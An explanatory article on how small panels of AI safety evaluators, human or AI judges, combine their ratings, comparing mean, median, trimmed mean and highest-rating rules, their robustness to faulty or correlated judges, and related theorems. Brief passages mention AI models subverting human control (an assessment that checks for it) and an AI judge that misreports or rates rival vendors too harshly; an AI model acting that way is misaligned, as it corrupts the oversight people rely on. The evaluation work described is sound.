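# How a small panel of AI safety evaluators should combine its ratings

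## What do panels of AI safety evaluators decide, and how can their ratings be combined?

A panel of AI safety evaluators is a group of people or AI models who look at the same evidence about an AI system and each rate how dangerous the system is or how badly it behaves. The evidence may be a transcript of a model answering questions about growing a pathogen, the log of an AI agent working in a computer network, or a company's documents on how it manages such risks. Panels are small, often with three to nine members, called judges. Judges seldom agree completely, so someone has to decide beforehand how to combine their ratings into one result. Social choice theorists, who study how groups make joint decisions, call this procedure an aggregation rule.

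The rule a panel uses to combine its ratings can determine the outcome. Suppose five judges rate a model's danger from 0 to 10 and give it 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if the panel's result is 5 or more. Averaging the ratings gives 4.2, which doesn't trigger the safeguards, while taking the highest rating gives 9, which does.

### Seven reviewers, nine companies

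The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses a human panel to grade the leading AI companies on their safety practices and publishes the results twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the procedure for the summer edition. Staff picked 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and added survey responses from five of them. Then they gave the material to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who coauthored the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

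The reviewers gave each company a letter grade per domain, measured against absolute standards. Each reviewer graded the domains that fitted their expertise. The institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer who thought that human uplift trials (experiments on how much a model helps people do harm) mattered most in risk assessment could base the grade mostly on them. Staff converted the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A− is 3.7 and F is 0. They averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

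Because grades are averaged within each domain and then across domains, each domain counts for a sixth of a company's overall score however many reviewers graded it. A reviewer therefore has more influence in a domain that few others graded. Each reviewer's grade in a domain makes up an eighteenth of the overall score if three reviewers graded it, and a forty-second if all seven did. Even a forty-second can change the order of companies with close scores. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, and if one reviewer had changed either company's grade in one domain by a full letter, that company's score would have shifted by at least 0.024, which could have swapped their places.

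The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers of the scorecard cannot tell, for example, whether a domain score of 2.0 came from four reviewers who all gave a C or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. Reviewers could write brief justifications, and the report quotes some of them, which recovers a little of the information lost in averaging.

The loss from averaging is probably tolerable for this index, which rates companies rather than single evaluations. The reviewers assess whether and how well a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but they do not examine the test results to decide whether a given model is dangerous. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the scores as "not certifications" of how safely individual models perform. No score triggers a safeguard, either. The Future of Life Institute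 wants to make companies' practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on them, and an average does that reasonably well. The loss may matter more to a panel that has to decide whether one model needs more protection before release, because a single reviewer's alarm may be the most important information it has.

### Panels of AI judges

Machines rate most individual results, partly because one evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts. Developers give the same transcript and instructions to several language models and combine the scores. Microsoft's *Grader*, a documentation page for software that tests AI agents, lists four rules that users can choose from: mean (the default), median, minimum and majority. Microsoft recommends the median for robustness against one outlying score, and the minimum for users who want a low score from any one model to be enough to fail the system.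 High scores are good in this software, so on a danger scale, where high scores are bad, the equivalent of the minimum is the maximum. MLflow, another toolkit for testing AI applications, offers majority vote, mean, minimum and maximum.

In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a grade wins only when more than half of the panel returns it, according to UK AISI's *model graded* page. Users can still choose the earlier behaviour, called "mode" on UK AISI's *multiple scorers* page, in which the most frequent grade wins even without a majority.

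These toolkits also differ in how they handle a judge who fails to answer, which can change a small panel's result. Microsoft's software drops the failed judge and combines the remaining ratings. MLflow's built-in rules stop with an error. Inspect still requires the same number of votes, so a panel with missing judges may return no grade. If the judge who gave the 9 in the example above had timed out, Microsoft's method would have left ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and even the strictest available rule would not have triggered the safeguards.

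Researchers who build such panels have not settled on a rule, and some have given no reason for theirs. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on making panels of AI judges robust, traces the practice back to a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, who averaged the scores of several smaller models "without justification". *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems in legal consultations, uses the median of three AI judges so that two can settle the score if the third is unusually strict or lenient. When one judge comes from the same vendor as the system under test, the benchmark drops that judge and averages the other two. The team also recalculated 168,383 sets of three scores using the mean, and in the two dimensions that call for the most professional judgment, more than half of the scores moved by over 0.05. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 have a median of 1 but a mean of 0.67, a score none of the judges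 gave.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on restoring the safety behaviour of language models that users have retrained, applied five rules to the same votes from three AI judges. Under its "optimistic" rule, one favourable vote is enough to credit the model with safe behaviour. On the smaller models, this rule made the repair look more successful than majority voting did. The paper uses majority voting for its headline results.

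*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a panel of four AI judges, so votes could tie. The paper scored a 2–2 split as "appropriate", in the system's favour. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter of the clinicians who rated the same answers, and a more conservative rule, such as requiring unanimity, seemed to match the clinicians better than majority vote did. The comparison covers only 50 items, and the paper treats the result as a hypothesis to test on a larger sample, but it is a useful warning that judges can agree and still be wrong.

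### Four assessors without a common score

Some outside evaluators combine nothing. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company and examine its models and safeguards. They look like a panel of four, but each has a task of its own:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring such behaviour out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would give it away.
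- METR, an evaluator of AI capabilities and risks, will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning is training by reward).
- Goodfire will study the internals of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for this work is the company's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.

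The evaluators also report separately. Apollo Research plans two reports. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce keeps editorial control of its own report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Nobody has announced a common scale or verdict.

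Under this arrangement, if Apollo Research finds that training rewards subversion, three reassuring reports on other subjects cannot offset that finding, as they could in an average. The drawback is that hardly any subjects are checked by more than one assessor. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have "very narrow scopes". If one of them misses a problem within its scope, there may be no other assessor to catch it. The board's committee or the public will still have to combine the findings, and will do so informally, without a written rule.

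### Flags, grades and probabilities

The available rules depend on what the judges submit. The simplest input is a yes-or-no flag for whether a system is dangerous. A quota rule flags the system when at least *k* of the *n* judges do. If *k* is more than half of *n*, the quota is a majority or stricter. If a single judge or any minority can raise the panel's flag, the quota amounts to a veto. In a panel of five, majority rule needs three flags, and a veto needs one or two.

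Judges can also give ordered grades, such as the letters in the AI Safety Index or the labels "low", "medium", "high" and "critical". A B is better than a C, but the letters don't show whether the step from B to C is as large as the step from D to F.

The third kind of input is a probability, such as a 10 percent chance that the model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The distance between two probabilities has a meaning that does not depend on the panel. Going from 10 to 20 percent adds one expected case in ten, and so does going from 50 to 60 percent.

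Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, explain why these differences restrict the choice of rule. The median needs only an order, since it is the middle rating when the ratings are ranked from lowest to highest. An average also needs distances between ratings. Its meaning is independent of the units used only if all acceptable scales are linear conversions of each other, of the form *ax* + *b* with *a* greater than zero. Temperature meets this condition, because averaging Celsius readings and converting the result to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first and then averaging. Earthquake severity does not meet it if experts could just as well use a linear scale as a logarithmic one.

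Letter grades can't be averaged either until someone assigns numbers to them, and the choice of numbers can change which company ranks higher. If one company gets B, B and F and another gets C, C and D, the first averages 2.0 and the second 1.67 on the usual scale (B = 3, C = 2, D = 1, F = 0). But if the panel thinks a failing grade in safety is much worse than a D and counts F as −2, the first company's average drops to 1.33, below the second's. The medians stay at B and C under any numbers that keep the grades in the same order. However, a median of B doesn't show the F, which may be what a regulator most needs to know about.

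Averaging danger ratings from 0 to 10 may mislead, even though they are already numbers, because the result depends on how much harm each point represents. Suppose the five judges think of each point as a tenfold increase in expected harm. Then the ratings 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 stand for harms of 100, 1,000, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000,000 units. The average harm is about 200 million units, which converts back to a rating of 8.3, while the plain average of the ratings is 4.2. The same ratings therefore fall below the threshold of 5 if the panel averages ratings, but well above it if the panel averages harms. Even if each point means only a doubling, the average harm corresponds to a rating of 6.8. The median is 3 however much harm a point represents. A panel that wants to use the mean should write down what a point represents before rating begins.

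### The rules, applied to one panel

Taking the ratings at face value, with equal steps between the points, the main rules give these results:

| Rule | Procedure | Result for 2, 3, 3, 4, 9 | 5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the ratings, divide by their number | 21 / 5 = 4.2 | No |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and the lowest rating, average the rest | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | No |
| Median | Take the middle rating | 3 | No |
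| Plurality (mode) | Take the most frequent rating | 3 | No |
| Second highest | Take the second rating from the top | 4 | No |
| Highest | Take the top rating | 9 | Yes |

The median, the second highest and the highest are all quantile rules, which return the rating at a fixed position in the sorted list. Dietrich and List define each rule by a number *p* between 0 and 1. With *n* judges, the rule returns the rating at position *pn*, rounded up to a whole number, counting from the lowest. In a panel of five, *p* = 0.5 gives the third rating (the median), *p* = 0.8 gives the fourth (the second highest) and *p* = 1 gives the fifth (the highest).

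When a threshold triggers the safeguards, each quantile rule is equivalent to a quota rule. The second-highest rating is 5 or more exactly when at least two judges give 5 or more, so using it with a threshold of 5 lets any two judges trigger the safeguards. Using the highest rating lets any single judge trigger them, and using the median amounts to majority rule. This makes the options easier to compare, since they differ only in how many judges it takes to trigger the safeguards. In the example, only one judge's rating reaches the threshold, so only the highest-rating rule triggers them.

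The mean requires no such minimum number of judges. One very high rating can make up for several moderate ones, but only within the limits of the scale. Here the four lower ratings add up to 12, so even a 10, the highest possible rating, from the fifth judge would bring the mean only to 4.4, short of the 5 needed to trigger the safeguards.

Dietrich and List also point out that the median minimises the sum of the distances to the judges' ratings, while the mean minimises the sum of the squared distances. Squaring makes a distant rating count for much more, which is why the 9 pulls the mean up to 4.2 but doesn't move the median. The median also has a democratic interpretation, as the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. Four of the five judges consider 3 not too high, and three consider it not too low. The trimmed mean is a method between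 these two rules. With five ratings, it equals the mean if none are dropped and the median if two are dropped from each end.

A panel with an even number of judges has two middle ratings, so it also needs a rule for combining them or choosing between them. Microsoft's software averages them. Dietrich and List mention taking the lower one or choosing one at random. With ratings of 2, 3, 6 and 7, the lower middle rating is 3, the average is 4.5 and the higher is 6, so whether the panel's rating reaches a threshold of 5 can depend on a rule that few people would think to specify.

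### Three aims

A rule for combining a safety panel's ratings should do three things. It should resist a judge who misreports, meaning one who submits a rating they do not believe in order to move the result. It should preserve a minority warning, meaning a high danger rating from fewer than half the judges, because those judges may have noticed what the others missed. It should also waste as little information as possible. Five careful ratings contain more information than any one of them, so a rule that discards most of them will usually be less accurate when all the judges are sound.

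These aims conflict. Using the highest rating preserves every warning, but it lets any one judge trigger the safeguards, whatever the other four ratings are. The median changes little when one judge is wild or dishonest, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect the 9. The mean uses all five ratings, but one extreme rating can move it a long way. A panel can make a miss, by passing a dangerous system, or raise a false alarm, by flagging a safe one. Rules that reduce misses tend to increase false alarms.

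How serious the conflict is depends on why the fifth judge gave a 9. The judge may have prompted the model differently and got it to complete a dangerous task that it failed in everyone else's tests. In that case the true danger is near 9, and every rule in the table except taking the highest rating produces a miss. Or the judge may have read the scale upside down and meant 1. The intended ratings are then 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, none of which reaches 5, so extra safeguards would be a false alarm. The judge may also believe the model deserves a 4 but give it a 9 because the judge works for a firm that sells safeguards, or is an AI model that tends to rate a rival vendor's systems too harshly. That would also be a false alarm, but because it is deliberate or systematic, it is likely to recur at the next evaluation.

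In all three cases the panel receives the same five numbers. A rule that uses only those numbers must return the same result each time, so it will be wrong in at least one case. The panel can decide in advance which mistake it would rather make, or it can collect more information, such as why one judge gave a 9, which transcript alarmed them, how they rated earlier cases and how accurate those ratings were, and whether they have ties to the developer. It should ask the same questions about the low ratings, because all four AI judges in the medical comparison were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

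## How much accuracy does each rule lose, with sound judges and with a faulty one?

A rule that ignores some ratings loses accuracy when every judge is sound and gains accuracy when one judge is badly wrong. To calculate both amounts, suppose a model's true danger is 3 on the scale from 0 to 10, and each judge's rating is 3 plus an error. The errors average zero and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same variance, σ², for every judge. They are also independent, though real judges' errors often aren't.

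The mean's error is the easiest to calculate. The variances of independent errors add, so if each judge's error has variance σ², the sum of *n* judges' errors has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*², which leaves σ²/*n*. If σ is 1 point, a single judge is typically off by 1 point, and the mean of five judges by √0.2, or about 0.45 points. No other unbiased rule does better when errors are normal, so the other rules are compared with the mean. A rule's statistical efficiency is the mean's variance divided by the rule's variance.

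For the median, take an odd panel of *n* = 2*m* + 1 judges. The middle rating falls at *x* when one judge gives *x*, *m* judges give less and *m* give more. If *f* is the density of a single rating and *F*(*x*) the chance that a rating is below *x*, the density of the median is

*n*!/(*m*!)² × *F*(*x*)^*m* × (1 − *F*(*x*))^*m* × *f*(*x*).

Integrating the squared error against this density gives the variance. For three judges it is exactly (1 − √3/π)σ², or 0.449σ², against 0.333σ² for the mean, so the efficiency is 74 percent. In very large panels the median's variance approaches πσ²/2*n*, and its efficiency falls to 2/π, or 64 percent. Similar integrals give the trimmed mean:

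| Efficiency with normal errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 7 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, one rating dropped at each end | 74% (same as the median) | 88% | 92% |
| Median | 74% | 70% | 68% |

An efficiency of 70 percent means that the median of five judges is about as accurate as the mean of three and a half judges. The loss is small in points on the scale. If σ is 1 point, the typical error is 0.45 for the mean of five, 0.48 for the trimmed mean and 0.54 for the median.

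The highest rating is a far worse estimate, because it is usually too high. In a panel of five sound judges, it lies 1.16σ above the truth on average, and its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) is 1.80σ². A single judge's error is σ², so a panel that wanted only the best estimate would do better to ask one judge than to take the highest of five. The highest rating's error grows with the number of judges, from 1.28σ² for three to 2.22σ² for seven. The second highest of five is much more accurate, with an error of 0.56σ². Panels normally take the highest rating to avoid a miss, even though it makes their estimates less accurate.

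### Larger errors than the bell curve allows

When errors are normal, one of more than 3σ turns up about once in 370 ratings. Under the double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it turns up about once in 70. The mean's variance is still σ²/*n*, since the derivation above didn't use the shape of the curve, but it is now larger than the median's, by 4 percent with three judges, 14 percent with five and 21 percent with seven. With five judges, the trimmed mean has a lower variance than either.

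The Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. If judges' errors follow it, the mean of their ratings varies as widely as a single judge's rating, no matter how many judges are on the panel.

A single faulty rating has a similar effect. If four of five judges are sound and the fifth gives a rating *d* points above the truth, the fault shifts the mean by *d*/5, and the mean squared error becomes (4σ² + *d*²)/25, which grows without limit as *d* grows. If the faulty rating lies above all the others, the median is the third lowest of the four sound ratings, however far away the fifth is. Its mean squared error is then 0.449σ², the same as for the median of three sound judges, as if the panel had lost both the faulty judge and a sound one.

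The table gives each rule's mean squared error for five judges and a σ of 1 point. Each faulty rating is 6 points too high, like the 9 in the panel of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 if the true score were 3.

| Five judges | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sound, normal errors | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| All sound, double exponential errors | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One rating 6 points too high | 1.60 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
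| Two ratings 6 points too high | 5.88 | 5.38 | 1.28 |

The trimmed mean is more accurate than the median in the first three rows, including the one with a faulty judge. The median is the better choice only if the panel expects two faulty judges who err in the same direction. The mean is less accurate than the median only when the faulty rating is about 2.7σ or more from the truth, so it still works well when a judge is slightly harsh or lenient.

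These figures assume that the judge who disagrees with the others is the faulty one. If the 9 is right and the other four judges missed the danger, the mean is the closest of the three rules, though still far off.

### How many faulty ratings does it take?

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of wrong ratings that can push the result arbitrarily far from the truth. One wrong rating can do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*. The median fails only when a majority of ratings are wrong, which means two judges of three, three of five or four of seven. No rule has a higher breakdown point than the median if it rises by a point whenever all the ratings do and treats high and low errors alike.

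Ratings that are too high cause false alarms and ratings that are too low cause misses, so safety panels have reason to treat the two separately. The next table gives the largest number of faulty ratings each rule can withstand.

| Rule | 3 judges | 5 judges | 7 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second highest, ratings too high | 1 | 1 | 1 |
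| Second highest, ratings too low | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Highest, ratings too high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest, ratings too low | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In a panel of seven, dropping two ratings at each end instead of one lets the trimmed mean withstand two faulty ratings, but lowers its efficiency from 92 to 82 percent.

The breakdown point makes the mean look worse than it is on a scale with fixed ends. If ratings run from 0 to 10, one judge can move the mean by at most 10/*n* points, which is 3.3 with three judges, 2 with five and 1.4 with seven. That can still move a result across a threshold.

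### Thirteen AI judges with spoiled scores

Anish Acharya and two colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested averaging against more robust rules in *RoPoLL*. They had 13 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, score answers from three public collections that rate quality rather than danger. In HelpSteer 2, trained human annotators had rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated them from 1 to 5 on four qualities. HelpSteer 3 contains pairs of answers in several languages, and the models had to reproduce how strongly people preferred one to the other.

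The team formed four panels of three judges and spoiled some of their scores on purpose. Each judge's scores for an answer had a fixed chance, from 0 to 50 percent, of being replaced in one of four ways:

- **Zeros:** every score becomes 0, as happens when software cannot read a judge's reply.
- **Inverted:** the scores become the mirror image of the correct ones, so a 4 turns into a 0.
- **Random extremes:** each quality gets either the lowest or the highest score, by the toss of a coin.
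- **Wild values:** the scores come from a Cauchy distribution centred 10 points above the truth, and can run into the thousands.

Each judge scored four or five qualities, so a judge's rating is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The team preferred the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the judges' points, to taking the median of each quality separately. To find it, a computer starts from the mean and weights each judge by one divided by the distance to the current estimate, so distant judges end up with little weight. It then recalculates the weighted mean and repeats the process until the estimate stops moving.

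Suppose three judges rate a model's capability and its tendency to misbehave, and give (8, 2), (2, 8) and (2, 2). The mean is (4, 4). Taking the median of each score separately gives (2, 2), which hides the fact that two of the three judges raised a concern. The geometric median is about (3.3, 3.3). *RoPoLL*'s proofs use an earlier result by Minsker, which guarantees that if four of five judges are within one point of the truth, the geometric median is within 1.03 points of it, whatever ratings the fifth judge gives. If only three of the five are that close, the geometric median is within 1.34 points. When judges give only one score per item, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, so it offers no added benefit to a panel that rates danger with a single number.

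The gains over averaging depended heavily on the kind of fault. With wild values, the mean's typical error was 10 to 1,000 times that of the geometric median. The largest gap came on HelpSteer 2 with 40 percent of ratings spoiled, where the error was 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median. But an error of 9.2 is also useless on a scale from 0 to 4. It is that large because, with 40 percent of ratings spoiled, two or more of the three judges are faulty for 35 percent of the answers. Software that rejected any score outside the scale would have caught nearly all of these faults before anyone combined the ratings.

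The random extremes are a better test because each spoiled score is one that a judge could have given. With 30 percent of ratings spoiled, a panel of three small models had a typical error of 1.18 on HelpSteer 2 under the geometric median, 19 percent lower than the error of about 1.45 under the mean on the same ratings. A single model with 675 billion parameters, spoiled at the same rate, had an error of 1.55, so most of the small panel's advantage came from using the geometric median instead of the mean. Separate medians did worse than the geometric median on random extremes. With zeros and inverted scores, the mean and the geometric median were within 0.3 points of each other on the panel for which *RoPoLL* reports the full comparison.

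When no ratings were spoiled, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 percent higher than the mean's, and less than 1 percent higher in half the comparisons. With three independent judges giving one score each, it would be about 16 percent higher. The gap is smaller with real judges partly because any error they all share shifts both results by the same amount.

The team also ran a control to check that robust rules help against faults rather than ordinary imprecision. The control replaced a growing share of the judges' ratings with the reference scores plus normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.8). The mean was slightly more accurate than the other rules, as the theory predicts. All the rules became more accurate as the share rose, which suggests that the real judges' ratings were further from the reference scores than the noisy ones were.

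### How often do AI judges fail on their own?

The researchers introduced nearly all the faults in these experiments themselves. Unreadable replies, the one natural failure that *RoPoLL* counts, made up 0.6 percent of ratings on HelpSteer 2, 3.4 percent on HelpSteer 3 and none on UltraFeedback. Failure rates differed widely between judges, and the smallest model failed on 33 percent of the HelpSteer 3 items. The team removed these failures from the runs without spoiled scores, so the results do not show how the rules compare on natural failures. The team calls a large test on natural failures the most important next step.

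If three judges each fail 3.4 percent of the time, independently, about 10 percent of items have at least one failed rating, but only 0.3 percent have two or more. Using the median would therefore protect the panel almost every time, as would software that recorded a failure as missing instead of as a 0. Recording a failure as 0 is a serious error on a danger scale, because 0 means harmless. If the true danger is 8 and every judge has a 3.4 percent chance of returning a spurious 0, the mean is too low by 0.27 points on average, and adding judges with the same failure rate does not reduce that error.

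The other natural fault is a consistent bias toward high or low ratings. On UltraFeedback, Anthropic's Claude models rated truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the reference scores, and several smaller models rated it higher by about as much. For most judges, a bias of that size is probably well below 2.7σ, so it falls in the range where averaging works well, especially if the panel includes both harsh and lenient judges.

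*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured how much of this lean a group removes. The study combined ten models with four rating scales and three prompt lengths to make 120 judges. Each judge rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity, with human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 serving as the truth. A single judge's average lean was small, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Groups of three judges built on different models reduced it by 37 percent for sentiment and 35 percent for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28 and 19 percent.

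If judges' leans were independent and centred on zero, averaging three judges would remove 42 percent of the lean, so the mixed groups came fairly close to that ideal. In groups of two to five, the second judge brought the largest improvement, and judges beyond the third added little. The gains taper off partly because of arithmetic, since averaging would shrink even independent leans by 29 percent with two judges, 42 with three, 50 with four and 55 with five.

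However, a lean is an average over hundreds of sentences, and a panel deciding about one model cares about the error on one item. On single sentences, the toxicity judges were off by an average of 0.61 points, almost four times their lean. Vaugrante and Hagendorff reported the effect of groups only for the lean, and did not compare the mean with the median.

*DLawBench* recalculated 168,383 three-judge scores and compared the mean with the median. With three judges, the two rules differ by one third of the difference between the top-to-middle gap and the middle-to-bottom gap. They therefore agree whenever the top and bottom scores are equally far from the middle one, however far that is. On *DLawBench*'s scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the rules ranged from 0.035 to 0.066, depending on what the judges were rating. The difference reached its largest possible value, 0.333,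 for scores such as 1, 1 and 0.

So the choice of rule matters for real panels even when nobody has tampered with the scores. Legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5 percent of 422 yes-or-no decisions, but this doesn't show which rule was more accurate, because the median and the rounded mean of three votes on a single yes-or-no question are always the same.

### When does the median find the truth?

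None of these rules helps if most of the panel errs in the same direction. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, for example, judges using a scale from −3 to 3 tended to overrate toxicity, by 0.31 points on average, and three judges who share that tendency cannot correct one another.

Dietrich and List prove a theorem that states what the median needs. It makes three assumptions about the judges:

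- They are independent, so that once the truth is fixed, one judge's rating gives no information about another's.
- They are homogeneous, meaning that their ratings follow the same probability distribution.
- They are competent. Each has a better than even chance of not rating too low, and also a better than even chance of not rating too high, whatever the truth is.

Under these conditions, the chance that the median is exactly right never falls as an odd-sized panel grows, and it approaches 100 percent. A judge can be competent without being exactly right most of the time. For example, a judge who rates too low 35 percent of the time, too high 35 percent of the time and exactly right 30 percent of the time is competent because they have a 65 percent chance of avoiding each kind of error. The median of three such judges' ratings is exactly right 44 percent of the time. This rises to 53 percent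 with five judges, 60 percent with seven and more than 99 percent with 101.

If each judge is more likely than not to err in the same direction, adding judges makes the median more likely to be wrong. Suppose the developer's documents are so reassuring that each judge has a 60 percent chance of rating the danger too low. Then the median is too low 65 percent of the time with three judges, 68 percent with five and 71 percent with seven.

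Dietrich and List consider their own assumptions very unrealistic. Homogeneity matters least, because a large panel only needs to be competent on average. Independence and guaranteed competence are harder to defend, since judges share evidence and the evidence is sometimes misleading. A second theorem therefore assumes only that judges tend to be competent, meaning that situations that push their chance of avoiding an error below one half are no more likely than situations that push it equally far above. Larger panels are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty, because adding judges cannot correct for evidence that misleads them all.

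Neither theorem shows that the median is more accurate than the mean. With independent normal errors, the mean also approaches the true value as judges are added, and it needs fewer judges to get equally close. The theorems are useful because they don't require errors to follow a particular distribution and, like the median itself, they only require that the grades have an order.

A panel that knows its judges tend to err in one direction can correct for this by replacing the median with a rating at another position in the sorted list. Dietrich and List cite a 2025 result by Kilinc that uses such a quantile rule and no longer requires judges to be more likely than not to avoid rating too low, and likewise too high. The chances of avoiding each error need only add up to more than 1, which is true of any judge who is sometimes exactly right. If judges rate too low 60 percent of the time, exactly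 right 20 percent and too high 20 percent, the median of five ratings is exactly right 26 percent of the time and the second highest is exactly right 40 percent of the time. To choose the right position, the panel has to know how often its judges err in each direction, which it can learn only from earlier cases where the true danger has since become clear.

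## Do more judges help when they make the same mistakes?

The figures so far mostly assume that judges err independently. Under that assumption, adding judges always helps a competent panel, as the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 with his jury theorem. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges vote on whether a model is dangerous, and each is right with probability *p*. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

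*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

and adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right. If *p* is above one half, the total approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. With judges who are right 70 percent of the time, it is 78 percent for three judges, 84 for five, 87 for seven and 90 for nine. If *p* is below one half, adding judges makes the majority less accurate, as it does the median.

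*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) uses the same assumptions to calculate how likely a particular vote is to be right. If each judge is right with probability *p* and the winning side leads by *d* votes, that side is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). For five judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, a unanimous vote is right 99 percent of the time and a 4–1 vote 93 percent. A 3–2 vote is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

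The theorem rests on the same assumptions as Dietrich and List's result for the median. One of these is independence, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) takes to mean that neither the other judges nor any outside factor influences a judge's vote. AI judges rarely meet that condition because they learn from overlapping text and often share training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

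### The effective number of judges

To measure the overlap, record a 1 for every item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item they get right. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' records. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. If each of *k* judges is right with probability *p*, the variance of their average record is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

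as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows. For *m* independent judges it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges, the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/φ, here 2.56, so even a thousand such judges would provide less information than three independent ones.

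| Average correlation φ | 3 judges | 5 judges | 7 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 2.78 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.09 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.43 |

The formula gives the variance of an average, but it doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI models that give stock tips, points out that for three judges this also depends on how often all three are right together. The paper assumes that items differ in difficulty, so each judge's chance of being right varies from item to item according to a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). Under this assumption, majority accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value to a single judge's as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, a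 majority of three is right 78 percent of the time with no correlation and 72 percent with a correlation of 0.4.

### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four collections. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three collections, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers.

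Kohli also simulated what the panel would have scored if the same judges had erred independently on items of the same difficulty.

| Collection | Effective judges | Panel majority | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

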